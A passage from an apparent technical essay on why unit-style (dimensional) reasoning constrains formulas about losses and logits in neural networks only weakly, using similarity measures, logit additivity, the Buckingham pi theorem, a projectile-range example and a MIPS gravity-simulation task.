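Kornblith and colleagues prefer a measure that is unchanged only by rotations and overall changes of scale. They argue that training favours some directions over others, and that networks with different random starts end up with similar main directions of variation. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) supports this for linear networks. Linear networks that start from small random weights and learn from the same data differ only by a rotation, even though other networks could do the same task with different angles. Training can therefore reproduce the same angles across runs even when the task doesn't require them.

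### How much of the filter comes back

Fixed scales do exclude some formulas before anyone looks at data. Logit differences have to add up: the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C must equal the difference between A and C. Suppose someone proposes that the logit difference between any two tokens is n_A/n_B, where n is how often each has appeared so far. With counts of 6, 2 and 1, this gives 3 + 2 = 5 for the two steps but 6 for the direct comparison, so the formula is impossible. Every formula that passes has the form

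$$\ell_A-\ell_B = g(A)-g(B).$$

For instance, n_A − n_B and ln n_A − ln n_B both pass. But g can be any function, just as the Buckingham pi theorem doesn't determine the function that relates the dimensionless groups.

Treating nats and tokens as units, like metres and seconds, is a sound way to check calculations about losses, but it would be wrong as a filter on what a network computes. A loss of 2.5 nats per token over 100 tokens makes 250 nats, just as a speed multiplied by a time makes a distance. With a rate, a total and a number of tokens as variables, the unit rules would keep 14 of the 237 short formulas, as in the velocity example. But the same rules forbid raising e to a number of nats, which the softmax does. That operation is valid because a nat comes from the logarithm of a ratio, so it is a pure number, like an angle in radians.

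Villar and colleagues give a physical example of what this costs. The distance L that a projectile flies depends on its speed v, its launch angle θ and the gravitational acceleration g. Units require

$$L=\beta(\theta)\,\frac{v^2}{g},$$

so they settle how L depends on v and g but leave β completely open, because θ is a pure number. The correct β is sin 2θ. When every variable is a count, a probability or a number of nats, the whole formula is in the position of β.

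One task that MIPS solved simulates gravity by adding a force to a velocity at each step, then adding the velocity to a position. A physicist would reject both sums because their terms have different units. They are correct in the simulation because the mass and the time step are both 1, so leaving them out doesn't change the integers.
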